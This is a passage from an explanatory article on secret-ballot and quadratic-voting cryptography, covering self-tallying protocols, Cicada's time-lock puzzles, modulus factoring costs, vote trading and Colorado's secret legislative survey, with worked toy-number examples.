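Voters could also hold the key themselves. *Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* (2025) tested a system in which voters can volunteer to hold a share. Volunteers' browsers create and store the keys, which the volunteers release with one click after voting ends. Of 40 participants, 30 volunteered. Participants rated a reward as the strongest encouragement and said that deposits and strict obligations would put them off. But in a statistical model of their actual choices, a sense of civic duty predicted volunteering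 better than an interest in rewards did.

The study reports that volunteers released their keys reliably, but it gives no figure. The stakes were also low, since participants were voting on how many extra tickets the key holders should receive in a raffle for a shopping voucher. Participants said they would be less willing to hold keys in votes on political or divisive topics, where secrecy is likely to matter most.

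Voters also care about the result, which makes them risky trustees. Suppose all thirty households in the courtyard hold shares of the key, and 12 of them support the shed. If 12 shares are enough to decrypt, the supporters can read the running tally and then decide how those who haven't voted yet should vote. If decryption takes 20 shares, they can't read the tally, but they can block the result by withholding their shares. Any threshold from 13 to 18 prevents them from doing either on their own. The range of safe thresholds shrinks if some of the other households forget to release their shares, and it disappears if the largest faction includes half the households.

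## Can a count be sealed without any trustees?

Voters can hide a count without trustees, but the known methods have weaknesses. In a self-tallying protocol, anyone can work out the result once all the ballots are in, so the person who votes last can work it out before voting. Time-lock puzzles hide the count from the last voter too, but they delay the result and are secure only while nobody can factor a certain large number. Organisations with enough computers can now factor the number used in the best-known voting system of this kind.

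### Masks that cancel out

In 2010, Feng Hao, Peter Ryan and Piotr Zieliński published a self-tallying protocol for yes-or-no votes in *Anonymous Voting by Two-Round Public Discussion*. Each voter hides their vote behind a mask. Multiplying all the ballots together cancels the masks and leaves only the number of yes votes.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla use the same small group as before, the remainders left when powers of 2 are divided by 23. In the first round, they choose the secret numbers 1, 2 and 3. Each publishes 2 raised to the power of their secret, so the board shows 2, 4 and 8. In a full-sized group, nobody could work out the secrets from the published numbers.

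Each voter also has a partner number, which is the sum of the secrets of everyone earlier in the list minus the sum of the secrets of everyone later. Ana's is −(2 + 3) = −5, Ben's is 1 − 3 = −2, and Carla's is 1 + 2 = 3. Ben doesn't know his partner number because he can't see the other secrets, but he can calculate 2⁻² by dividing Ana's published number, 2, by Carla's, 8. The result is 1/4, which equals 6 in this group because 6 × 4 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

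In the second round, Ben computes his mask by raising this 6 to the power of his secret, which gives 36, or 13 modulo 23. A voter who supports the proposal posts their mask multiplied by 2, and one who opposes it posts the mask unchanged.

| | Secret | Partner | Secret × partner | Yes votes | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −5 | −5 | 1 | 13 |
| Ben | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 13 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
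| All three | | | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The three ballots multiply to 2,028, which leaves a remainder of 4. Since 4 is 2², there were two yes votes. Ana and Ben posted the same number although they voted differently, so no one can tell from the number alone how either of them voted.

The masks cancel out no matter which secrets people choose. Ana's exponent contains −1 × 2 because Ben comes after her, and Ben's contains +2 × 1 because Ana comes before him. Every other pair cancels in the same way. As in Helios, each voter also proves in zero knowledge that their ballot contains 0 or 1 yes votes.

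Ballot privacy is very strong here. Ben and Carla would both have to reveal their secrets before anyone could read Ana's ballot, and in a courtyard of thirty households, the other 29 would all have to collude. Under threshold encryption, three trustees out of five could read a ballot by colluding.

### What the last voter can see

Before Carla votes, she can multiply Ana's ballot by Ben's to get 169, which reduces to 8. Multiplying that by her own mask, 6, gives 48, which reduces to 2, so Ana and Ben have cast one yes vote between them. Carla now knows that they are split and that her vote will decide the result. She is in the same position as the last household in the courtyard, which saw the count on Sunday evening.

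If people simply post their ballots one after another, the last voter can learn the result before voting, whatever masks are used. By definition, anyone can compute the result of a self-tallying vote from a complete set of ballots. The last voter can therefore prepare a yes ballot and a no ballot in private, compute the result with each, and post whichever they prefer.

A public tally would help many more people vote strategically. Ben, who votes second, can read Ana's vote only if Carla helps him by sharing her mask. Likewise, any group that includes everyone who has yet to vote can read the count so far. If five neighbours wait until the other 25 households have voted, they can pool their masks, read the count and plan their five ballots together.

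### Committing first, and voters who drop out

In *A Fair and Robust Voting System by Broadcast* (2012), Dalia Khader, Ben Smyth, Ryan and Hao proposed fixing this by adding a round in which every voter commits to their finished ballot before anyone posts one. Carla can post a hash of her 12, for example, as she would under commit-reveal. When Ana and Ben then post their ballots, she can still work out the result before they can, but she can no longer change her vote.

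However, she can refuse to post the ballot. Ana's and Ben's masks do not cancel without hers, so nobody else would learn the result. A voter can block the result this way deliberately because they dislike it, or accidentally by losing their phone.

The 2012 protocol therefore includes a recovery round, in which the remaining voters remove the parts of their masks that involve the missing one. Ana raises Carla's published number, 8, to the power of her own secret and gets 8. Ben does the same with his secret and gets 64, which reduces to 18. Multiplying these by the two ballots gives 13 × 13 × 8 × 18 = 24,336, which reduces to 2, meaning that one of the two voted yes. Ana and Ben also have to prove that they used the same secrets as before.

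With this addition, Carla can no longer block the result, but she can still choose whether her ballot is counted. Voters have the same choice under commit-reveal, and in both cases deposits can discourage them from leaving their ballots out.

Recovery can also reveal how a missing voter voted. The numbers that Ana and Ben publish multiply to 144, which leaves 6, Carla's mask. If a slow connection delays her ballot too long, her vote isn't counted, yet anyone can divide the ballot, 12, by 6 and see that she voted yes. Somebody who intercepted the ballot and kept it off the board could do the same.

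Dropouts become likely as the electorate grows. If each household has a 95 per cent chance of finishing, all thirty will finish only about 21 per cent of the time. In most votes, the households that finished would have to come back for a recovery round. If one of them dropped out then, the rest would have to exclude it too and start the recovery again.

Unlike in ordinary commit-reveal, nobody opens an individual ballot in this protocol. But voters have to publish keys before they commit, and everyone who published one has to stay involved until the end. That may be acceptable for a committee of ten, but a DAO with thousands of token holders would struggle.

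### Quadratic ballots that count themselves

In a self-tallying quadratic vote, each ballot needs a proof that it stays within the voter's budget. Zhou and colleagues provide one in QV-net, which they describe as the first decentralised scheme for quadratic voting. Their proof shows that the squares of several hidden numbers add up to another hidden number.

A simple textbook way to prove this is to test an equation at a random point. Suppose a voter casts 8 votes on one issue and 6 on another, so the squares add up to 100.

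1. The voter commits to 8, 6 and 100. They also pick two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and commit to them, to 8 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 54 and to 3² + 5² = 34.
2. The voter receives a random challenge, say 10.
3. The voter answers with 8 × 10 + 3 = 83 and 6 × 10 + 5 = 65.
4. Anyone can check these answers against the commitments, and then check that 83² + 65² = 100 × 10² + 2 × 54 × 10 + 34.

Both sides of the last equation equal 11,114. The checker can work out the right-hand side from the commitments, without opening them. If a voter cast 9 and 6, whose squares add up to 117, but claimed that the sum was 100, the equation would hold for at most two challenges. With an enormous range of possible challenges, the voter has almost no chance of getting one of those two. The random numbers are also enormous in practice, so the answers reveal nothing about the votes.

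In this version, the voter sends one answer for every issue. QV-net's proof is succinct, meaning it stays short even for a long ballot. Zhou and colleagues add a range proof that covers numbers hidden under different keys. Self-tallying ballots need this because the masks act as keys and differ between voters.

Neither proof uses pairings, the operation that Park and Rivest needed to square encrypted votes. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the system's speed to this. In tests based on real DAO votes, casting a ballot took a few milliseconds and tallying took at most 255 milliseconds.

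Computing time is therefore no obstacle, but the last voter can still learn the count early. Zhou and colleagues claim "maximal ballot secrecy", under which each voter learns only the final tally and their own ballot. This limits what voters learn but not when they learn it, so it doesn't rule out Carla's early look at the count. She could have worked out the others' total anyway by subtracting her own vote from the final result.

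Self-tallying alone does not help if some ballots never arrive. To hide the count from late voters, a DAO would have to make everyone commit to their QV-net ballots before posting them. It would also need a recovery procedure for token holders who commit and then disappear. The extra rounds matter more under quadratic voting than in Carla's yes-or-no vote, because late voters have more to gain.

### Locking a value for a set time

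A time-lock puzzle hides a value behind a calculation that takes a long time, however many computers work on it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described the standard version in 1996. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and repeats. With a modulus of 77, squaring 2 ten times gives

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

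Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a second computer doesn't help. The results repeat here only because 77 is so small. A real puzzle has a modulus with hundreds of digits and needs many billions of squarings.

Somebody who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the answer without doing all ten squarings. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴. Modulo 77, powers of 2 repeat after (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With a large enough modulus, finding the two factors would take far longer than doing all the squarings.

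If every ballot were a time-lock puzzle that stayed locked until voting closed, nobody could see the running tally, and voters wouldn't have to come back to open their ballots. But counting 1,000 ballots would take 1,000 long calculations.

### Adding puzzles together

Cicada avoids this by combining the puzzles, so that somebody has to solve only the one containing the total. Glaeser and colleagues built it on a 2019 method by Giulio Malavolta and Aravind Thyagarajan for adding up locked values.

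A Cicada ballot looks much like one in exponential ElGamal. The organisers publish three numbers, g, h and y, where h is the result of squaring g T times. To cast v votes, a voter picks a random number r and posts

A = gʳ and B = yᵛ × hʳ

In ElGamal, the trustees remove the factor that hides the vote by raising A to the power of a secret key. In Cicada, the key is public and equals 2 to the power of T. It is so large that the only known way to raise A to that power without the factors of the modulus is to start with A and square T times in sequence.

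For example, let the modulus be 77, T be 10, g be 2 and y be 3. Then h is 16.

| | Yes votes | r | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 8 | 45 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 2 | 48 |
| All three multiplied | 2 | 8 | 25 | 36 |

After voting closes, anyone can take the last row and square 25 ten times, which gives 4. Dividing 36 by 4 gives 9, which is 3², so there were two yes votes.

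The solver must then prove the result to the voting contract, which can't feasibly repeat billions of squarings. Cicada uses a method by Benjamin Wesolowski for this. The contract issues a random prime number, say 7, and the solver divides the exponent 1,024 by 7, getting 146 with remainder 2. The solver submits 25¹⁴⁶ modulo 77, which is 58. The contract then confirms that 58⁷ × 25² equals 4 modulo 77. This takes only a few multiplications, however long the original calculation was. Each check uses about 101,000 gas.

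Anyone can solve the puzzle, so nobody can block the result by losing a key or refusing to help. Voters cannot copy each other's ballots, because each ballot's validity proof includes the voter's identity.

### Choosing the delay

Cicada's puzzles, like those in Riggs, have to take longer to solve than the voting period lasts. Nobody can start solving for the final total until the last ballot is in, so the result of a seven-day vote arrives at least seven days after voting ends.

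The organisers also have to guess how fast other people's computers are. Suppose they choose a puzzle that takes a typical machine seven days. Someone whose machine is three and a half times as fast can solve it in two days. By Sunday evening, that person could know the count as it stood on Friday evening, and the votes cast since then might be too few to matter. The organisers can guard against this by making the puzzle three and a half times as long, but people with typical machines would then need more than three weeks to find the result.

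Trustees can avoid this delay by decrypting the total as soon as voting closes. The delay may not matter to an organisation that can wait a few weeks to fund a project, but it would matter to one that has to respond to an attack on its treasury.

### Fitting a quadratic ballot into one puzzle

A quadratic ballot contains a number for each issue, and Glaeser and colleagues pack these numbers into a single one. They assign each issue its own prime, then find a number that, when divided by each prime, leaves the ballot's number for that issue as the remainder.

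Suppose a voter casts 8 votes on the first issue and 6 on the second, and the primes are 101 and 103. The packed ballot is 109, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 101 and 6 when divided by 103. Another voter who casts 6 and 8 would submit 10,308. The two ballots add up to 10,417, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by either prime, matching the 14 votes each issue received.

This kind of packing is also preserved under multiplication, so it suits quadratic voting. The square of 109 is 11,881, which leaves 64 when divided by 101 and 36 when divided by 103, so it contains the cost of the votes on both issues. The voter submits a puzzle containing 109, a second puzzle containing 11,881, and a proof that the second number is the square of the first. One proof covers every issue, whereas the packing used in earlier private voting systems would require a separate proof for each.

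The voter still has to show that 64 and 36 add up to the budget of 100 without revealing either number. They commit to each remainder, prove that the commitments match the second puzzle, and open only the sum. The second puzzle is used only to check the budget, so only the first goes into the running total.

Cicada requires the squares of a voter's votes to add up to exactly the budget, because this makes the check simpler. Glaeser and colleagues point out that voters should want to use all their credits anyway. But with whole votes and only two issues, a voter with 100 credits could cast only 10 and 0, 8 and 6, 6 and 8, or 0 and 10. Casting 7 and 5 would use 74 credits, so the contract would reject the ballot.

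Organisers could fix this by adding four dummy issues whose results have no effect. Every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, counting zero as a square, so a voter could always use up the leftover credits exactly. The voter who wanted to cast 7 and 5 votes has 26 credits left, and could put 5 votes on one dummy issue and 1 on another.

The size of the packed numbers is a harder problem. Each prime must be larger than the total number of votes its issue could receive, or the total would wrap round. If 1,000 voters can each cast up to ten votes on an issue, each prime must exceed 10,000, and packing five issues together would produce numbers of more than 20 digits. The cheap type of puzzle that Cicada uses on Ethereum suits only small totals, because the solver has to find the exponent of y by trial and error. a16z crypto, where several of Cicada's designers worked, gives 2³²,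 about 4.3 billion, as an example of a manageable limit. A large quadratic vote would therefore need either a separate puzzle for each issue or a costlier type of puzzle that can hold larger numbers.

### What a ballot costs

Glaeser and colleagues tested Cicada on auctions, yes-or-no votes, and cumulative votes, in which people divide a fixed number of votes among several candidates. They also designed a version for quadratic voting but did not measure its cost.

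| Ballot | Gas to submit it |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 418,358 |
| Cumulative, two candidates | 3,391,514 |
| Cumulative, six candidates | 10,208,185 |

The yes-or-no ballot cost about $11 at the time. It used about 13 times as much gas as PSE estimated for a MACI message and about 70 times as much as PSE estimated for a DAVINCI vote. Those systems check many votes with one proof, whereas Cicada's contract checks each ballot separately.

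Most of the extra work for cumulative votes comes from proving that no number in the ballot is negative. Without that proof, a voter with 10 votes could give one candidate 1,000 and another −990. To prove that a hidden 6 is not negative, the voter calculates 4 × 6 + 1 = 25 and shows that it is the sum of three squares, such as 16, 9 and 0. This works for every whole number from zero upwards, but never for a negative number. The voter therefore needs three proofs about squares for each candidate.

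A packed quadratic ballot needs only one proof about squares, but it also needs the proofs about remainders, so these figures don't show whether it would cost more than a cumulative ballot. a16z crypto lists quadratic voting as a possible extension of Cicada, but warns that more complex voting rules may be too expensive for Ethereum's main network. Such rules could be practical on the cheaper networks that run on top of it.

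### Ballots after the deadline

Cicada keeps individual ballots private only for a limited time. Each ballot is a puzzle like the total, so after the deadline anyone can solve Ana's and see her vote. Solving 1,000 ballots takes 1,000 times as much work as solving the total, but someone with 1,000 machines could solve them all in the same time.

If the organisers added Semaphore, a solved ballot would show the vote but not who cast it. Glaeser and colleagues also describe an extension that hides ballots permanently. Without either addition, Cicada is closer to Shutter, which opens every ballot after the vote, than to a secret ballot.

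### Who knows the factors?

Cicada has no trustees during the vote, but anyone who knows the factors of its modulus can read the running tally at any time. Before the vote, someone usually creates the modulus by picking two large primes and multiplying them, and voters have to trust that person to forget the primes.

Glaeser and colleagues suggest having several people generate the modulus jointly, so that none of them learns the factors alone. Enough of them could still collude to read the count, as trustees could, but unlike trustees they are not needed once the modulus exists, so they cannot hold up the result. Class groups, another type of mathematical group, need no trusted setup, but Glaeser and colleagues found them too costly to use on a blockchain.

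Someone could also find the factors by computation. Cicada's modulus has 1,024 bits, about 309 digits, and Glaeser and colleagues acknowledged that cryptographers no longer consider this size safe. They chose it to save gas and argued that it only has to resist factoring until the vote ends. They cited a 2012 estimate that factoring such a number would take about a year, much longer than most votes on a blockchain. When they wrote the paper, the largest number of this type publicly factored had 829 bits.

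That record fell twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, and Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced that he had factored an 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis, who works at Anthropic, used idle GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. The calculation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs and used about 30 GPU-years, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks these records.

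Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit number of this type. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record, or roughly 900 GPU-years. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that cryptographers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere estimate it would take a single processor core 500,000 to a million years. The two figures are consistent if one GPU does the work of roughly 550 to 1,100 cores.

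The 2012 estimate of a year is misleading because factoring, unlike repeated squaring, goes faster with more machines. If the work divided perfectly, 47,000 GPUs could do 900 GPU-years of work in a week. In practice some stages are hard to divide, so an attacker would need more GPUs. At $2 an hour per GPU, 900 GPU-years would cost about $16 million. That is far too much to spend to see the tally early in most votes, but several DAOs control hundreds of millions of dollars.

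An attacker who knew the factors could forge the count as well as read it. Wesolowski's proof is convincing only if the solver can't calculate certain roots modulo the modulus. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, an honest solver submits 58 to prove that squaring 25 ten times gives 4. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can claim that it gives 27 and submit 38 instead. The contract confirms that 38⁷ × 25² equals 27 modulo 77 and then divides 36 by 27, again modulo 77. The result is 27, or 3³, so the contract announces three yes votes when there were only two. Anyone who did the squarings honestly would discover the fraud, but the contract might already have paid out the money.

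### One modulus for many votes

a16z crypto argues that factoring the modulus after a vote does no harm, because the ballots become readable by then anyway. This is right if the organisers never use that modulus again. If they do, an attacker who factors it once can follow the running tally of every later vote as it happens. The modulus then has to stay secure for as long as anyone uses it, not just for the length of one vote.

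Reusing a modulus also spreads the attacker's costs over more votes. A DAO that votes weekly for two years would hold 104 votes under one modulus, so a $16 million attack at the start would cost about $150,000 per vote. If several DAOs shared the modulus, the cost per vote would be even lower. The attacker would also have no deadline, and could use fewer GPUs for a year.

Organisers could create a new modulus for every vote, although they would have to repeat the trusted setup each time. An attacker may be able to share much of the work between different moduli, so this may be a less complete answer to the problem of reuse than it once seemed. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) showed under standard assumptions that, for large enough numbers, factoring many together takes fewer computing resources per number than factoring each alone. Antipov reports a newer proposal from Google DeepMind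 in which a preparation stage needs about as many resources as factoring one 1,024-bit number, and each number after that needs about 30 times fewer.

| Task | Estimated GPU-years | GPUs needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Factor the 896-bit record number | 30 | 1,600 |
| Factor one 1,024-bit modulus | 900 | 47,000 |
| Factor each further 1,024-bit modulus after preparation | 30 | 1,600 |

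If the proposal works as predicted, an attacker who had done the preparation could factor a new modulus during a week of voting for about half a million dollars. Nobody has built it, and the predicted saving comes from a mathematical model, so the last row is much less certain than the first.

A larger modulus is the safer remedy. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit number would be about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit record, which is beyond any existing GPU cluster. But each multiplication on the blockchain would take about four times as much work, so a ballot that cost $11 would cost several times as much. The small modulus made Cicada affordable on Ethereum.

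## What does hiding the running tally cost, and what does it not prevent?

Hiding the running tally deprives late voters of exact numbers, but they can still act on polls, trade votes and learn from earlier results. It also removes information that could help voters unite against an unpopular option or resist a hostile proposal, and it makes the result harder to check. Publishing the ballots after the deadline avoids some of these problems but makes vote trades easier to enforce.

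### Polls and announcements

Dery, Tassa and Yanai (2019), in *Fear Not, Vote Truthfully*, present a voting protocol that reveals only the winners. They concede that even this cannot stop strategic voting altogether, because voters can still act on information from polls, rumours and other sources.

Rough information is enough for some kinds of strategic voting. A neighbour who had chatted with most of the others could have told the Sunday household that the playground was far behind.

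Overturning a lead under quadratic voting takes more precise information than deciding that an option is hopeless. Suppose the playground leads by 8 votes, and the household with $100 at stake knows only that the lead is equally likely to be any whole number from 6 to 10. To be sure of winning, it would need 11 votes, which cost $121. Ten votes cost $100 and win 90 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win, so they lose $10 on average. Smaller purchases also lose money on average, so the household does best to buy nothing. If it knew the exact lead, it could win at a profit whenever the lead was 6, 7 or 8. Hiding the tally therefore protects better against this tactic than against voters abandoning hopeless options.

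Voters can also announce their own ballots, and no protocol can stop them. If a few large holders in a DAO say how they voted, and people believe them, they may reveal most of the count. Where voters can open their own sealed ballots early, they can prove how they voted, and enough of these proofs add up to a partial tally. MACI makes such proof worthless, but people may believe a well-known holder without it.

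### Vote trading

Hiding the running tally does not stop voters from agreeing to support each other's proposals, because they can agree before anyone has voted. Kovalchuk and colleagues give an example with three voters who each have three coins and care about a different proposal. Under the credit form of quadratic voting, a voter who puts all three coins on one proposal casts √3, or about 1.73, votes for it. If all three voters instead put one coin on each proposal, every proposal gets three votes.

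The deal works because the first vote on any proposal takes the fewest credits. Four voters with 100 credits each could cast 10 votes each for their own proposals. If each instead put 25 credits on each of the four proposals, each proposal would get 5 votes from every voter, or 20 in total. In general, a group of k voters can multiply the votes for each member's proposal by √k. The proposals and objections of people outside the deal then count for relatively less.

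Other voting rules reward the same deal differently. The table shows how many votes each proposal gets from the three voters with three coins.

| Rule | Each voter supports only their own proposal | Each voter supports all three |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: one vote per coin | 3 | 3 |
| Type 1: the voter divides the coins, and each part yields its square root | 1.73 | 3 |
| Type 2: the voter divides the square root of the whole stake | 1.73 | 1.73 |
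| Type 3: the square root of the whole stake counts for every proposal | 1.73 | 5.20 |

Voters gain nothing from trading under the linear rule or type 2. This fits Tamai and Kasahara's finding, which Kovalchuk and colleagues cite, that QV is less resistant to collusion than linear voting. Type 3 rewards trading most, because supporting somebody else's proposal uses none of a voter's own votes. Kovalchuk and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a type 3 voter can take bribes from any number of people at once.

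Under type 1, each party to the deal has a reason to break it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree to spread their coins, but Ana secretly puts all three of her coins on her own proposal.

| | Votes for Ana's proposal | Votes for Ben's | Votes for Carla's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trades | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Everyone keeps the deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ana breaks the deal | 3.73 | 2 | 2 |

If nobody else votes, the totals reveal whether Ana kept her word, but among thousands of other ballots, Ben and Carla could not tell. If they also cannot see her ballot and she cannot prove what it contains, the deal depends entirely on trust. This kind of ballot secrecy can therefore stop strangers from trading votes, but it is much less effective at stopping friends.

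If the vote used Shutter, Ben and Carla could check Ana's ballot after the deadline and refuse to deal with her again. They could also have required a deposit that she would lose if her published ballot broke the agreement. A system that hides the count only until voting closes therefore leaves vote trading about as easy to enforce as an open vote does. To make deals unenforceable, a system has to keep ballots secret permanently and give voters no receipt that proves how they voted.

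### What the published result gives away

Once the totals are published, voters can use them as an opinion poll for the next vote. If the same three options for the courtyard are put to a vote again next year, the playground's supporters will remember that it got only a handful of votes, and many will switch to the garden before anyone has posted a ballot.

Exact totals can also reveal individual votes when voters have different weights. Suppose four members of a DAO hold 100, 60, 25 and 10 tokens, and all of them vote. If a proposal gets 125 votes in favour, the holders of 100 and 25 must have voted yes and the other two no, because no other combination adds up to 125.

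One remedy is to announce only whether the proposal passed. Li and Li (2026), in *Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure*, point out that this doesn't hide the totals from the people who run the count if they have to decrypt them to find the winner. In their design, nobody sees the totals:

1. Each voter encrypts a contribution and proves in zero knowledge that it is either zero or exactly the voter's registered weight.
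2. Trustees add up the encrypted contributions.
3. The trustees jointly compare the encrypted sum with the number of votes needed to pass, and decrypt only the answer.

Li and Li prove that the trustees cannot get a false result accepted even if all of them are dishonest. Their test version has five trustees, and any four could collude without learning the totals. But because all five are needed to decrypt the totals, one missing trustee could block the decryption, as happened in the cryptologists' own election.

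Dery and colleagues use secret shares instead of encryption. Voters split each number on their ballots into random shares, one for each of several talliers. Each tallier adds up its shares, and the talliers then jointly compare the candidates' totals two at a time, learning only which is larger. At least half the talliers would have to collude to learn more. Each comparison took no more than 15 milliseconds with up to nine talliers. Unlike Li and Li's design, this one gives a correct result only if the talliers follow the procedure.

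A milder option is to publish percentages. *Kite* (Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which DAO members can secretly delegate their voting power. When few delegates vote, exact totals could reveal how much power each one has, so a committee decrypts the totals and publishes only each option's share. Percentages can still reveal the delegates' relative power. If only two delegates vote, on opposite sides, and the result is 75 to 25 per cent, one has three times the other's power. Nazirkhanova and colleagues therefore suggest announcing only the winner in such cases, although the committee would still see the totals.

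Voters who learn only who won can't distinguish a narrow defeat, which might be worth contesting again, from a hopeless one. A bare list of winners would also have been of little use to the Colorado legislators, who wanted a ranking.

### What voters can do with a visible count

A public count can help a divided majority unite. Suppose 13 households in the courtyard want the shed, 9 want the playground and 8 want the garden, and the playground and garden supporters all rank the shed last. If everybody votes sincerely in a sealed ballot, the shed wins, although 17 of the 30 households rank it last. With a public count, garden supporters who had not yet voted could see that the playground was ahead of the garden. If five of them switched, the playground would win with 14 votes.

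The courtyard could get the same benefit from two sealed rounds. The first would eliminate the garden, and the playground would then beat the shed by 17 votes to 13. All the households would see the first result at the same time, so nobody would gain by voting late. In the second round, each could safely vote for the option it preferred. However, everyone would have to vote twice, and some might vote strategically in the first round to influence which options reach the second.

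A running tally can also show people whether their votes are likely to matter, and Nazirkhanova and colleagues worry that voters who can't see one may abstain. Turnout in France's western territories rose once people there no longer knew the mainland result before voting, but those voters had been learning that the contest was already decided, rather than close.

Nazirkhanova and colleagues suggest a compromise in which organisers occasionally publish a tally with random errors added. This could work well under quadratic voting, because a household that knows the lead only to within two votes may be unable to overturn it profitably. The organisers would have to publish such tallies sparingly. If they released 100 versions with independent errors while the true count barely changed, anyone could average them and reduce the typical error to a tenth of its size. Whoever adds the errors also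 has to see the real tally first.

Some voters save effort by looking at how others have voted. PSE argues for private voting but acknowledges that few token holders have time to study every proposal. On a technical question, following a respected developer may produce a better vote than reading the proposal in a hurry, but it also risks the herding that theorists describe.

An expert can publish a recommendation without revealing a ballot, but followers have to trust that the ballot matches the recommendation. This matters most when the expert is also a delegate who votes on their behalf. PSE points out that a delegate with a secret ballot could publicly endorse one side and vote for the other. It suggests keeping members' choice of delegate private while making delegates vote in public.

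Delegates who vote in public while the poll is open may reveal most of the running tally. Delegates cast an average of 70 per cent of the votes in Nouns between August 2021 and September 2025, according to Nazirkhanova and colleagues. Kite reduces the problem by keeping each delegate's voting power encrypted, so even when a delegate's choice is public, observers can't see how many votes it added. But if voting power is hidden, members may not notice that one delegate has gathered enough to decide a vote alone.

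Delegates could instead cast sealed ballots that are opened after the deadline. Members could still hold delegates to account and replace them before the next vote. Members would lose only the chance to copy a delegate's ballot in the current vote, and delegates could partly make up for that by publishing a recommendation.

### Rallying against a hostile proposal

Hiding the tally is hardest to justify when a proposal is an attack on the organisation itself. In 2024, many saw a proposal at Compound, an Ethereum lending service governed by its token holders, as an attempt to exploit the DAO. Members were urged to vote no while voting was still open. PSE discusses this as a case where a private vote might have helped the attacker, because a public count can show defenders that they are losing while they still have time to respond.

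PSE replies that this is an extreme case and doesn't outweigh the other threats that private voting guards against. It also argues that defenders are at a disadvantage whether or not the tally is hidden, because only the malicious proposer knows how many tokens they control across all their accounts. On this view, a hidden tally leaves an existing imbalance in place but doesn't help the attacker.

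This reply is right about an attacker who waits until the final minute to vote. A public count would mislead the defenders and show the attacker how many votes to cast. If the count were sealed, neither side would know how many votes it needed.

The reply is weaker if the attacker's supporters vote early, perhaps because they are numerous and hard to coordinate. Suppose they have cast 500,000 votes for the proposal and the defenders have cast 200,000 against it. The defenders could see from a public tally that they needed more than 300,000 extra votes, but not from a sealed one. They could still read the proposal and warn other voters, but a warning about its text would probably be less effective than evidence that it was about to pass.

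A DAO can reduce this drawback without showing the tally throughout the vote. Shutter already reveals who has voted and with how many tokens, so members would notice if a 500,000-token account took part, and could guess which side it was on. A DAO could also open the sealed votes before an objection period like Lido's. Defenders would then learn exactly how many votes supported the attack, and the attacker could not add more.

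### Representatives and the public record

Ordinary voters need ballot secrecy to protect them from pressure, but elected representatives are supposed to answer to the public for their votes. This difference was central to the Colorado case, in which the Public Trust Institute, a nonprofit, and David Fornof sued the legislature in July 2023 over its anonymous quadratic voting. KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) reports that Judge David Goldberg asked at a hearing whether the system was "a cloak, under which these legislators can hide".

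The legislators argued that they had not held a meeting, because each filled in the survey alone. They also said the survey was a snapshot of opinion and decided nothing, because every bill still had to go through public hearings and votes. The Denver District Court rejected both arguments in January 2024. The judge held that sending separate ballots to a vendor, which then reported the combined result to everyone, amounted to a "serial meeting". He also held that ranking the bills meant adopting a position, which Colorado law forbids public bodies to do by secret ballot.

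Some legislators say the survey had consequences. KUNC reports that a bill to buy cameras that detect wildfires ranked low in the secret House survey and died year after year without a public vote in that chamber. Citizens could not find out who had opposed it.

The judge wrote that a legislator's rankings can reveal "trading relationships" with colleagues, and that the public has a right to know about them. Published rankings let citizens see signs of a deal between legislators, but they also let the legislators check that their partners kept it. A secret ballot would make such deals harder to enforce, but also harder for anyone else to detect. For representatives, the case for a public record seems stronger, because voters can punish a bad deal only if they know about it.

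In March 2024, two months after the ruling, the legislature exempted itself from parts of the open meetings law. KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers broke a transparency law* (2024) reports that the sponsors said the old rules were vague and discouraged members from talking to one another. Wilson's *Colorado lawmakers pass bill to narrow open meetings law for Legislature* reports that under the new act, a meeting requires enough members to be in discussion at the same time, and a series of separate messages no longer counts. This undercuts the judge's finding about serial meetings, but his finding about secret ballots rested on a different part of the law.

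Goodland reports in *The votes are in* that the Democrats gave up quadratic voting (QV) when they ran their named survey that April, although the ruling had allowed it. Members instead picked a limited number of bills in each of three categories. KUNC found a five-way tie for first place among the more expensive bills in the Senate. One tie proves little, but it resembles the "big blob" that had led the legislators to adopt QV.

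In 2024, opponents of the new act withdrew an initiative to repeal it, according to KUNC's *Group abandons ballot initiative to restore Colorado Legislature transparency rules* (2024), and a repeal bill died in committee the following year. In 2026, campaigners proposed a constitutional right to know that would require governments to show clear and convincing evidence to justify closing a meeting or withholding a record. Officials who knowingly broke the rules would face a penalty of at least $1,000 per violation, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Proposed ballot initiative would add ‘a fundamental right to know’* (2026).

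None of this requires a public running tally, and the Democrats could have kept quadratic ballots in their named survey.

### Fees, delays and checking the count

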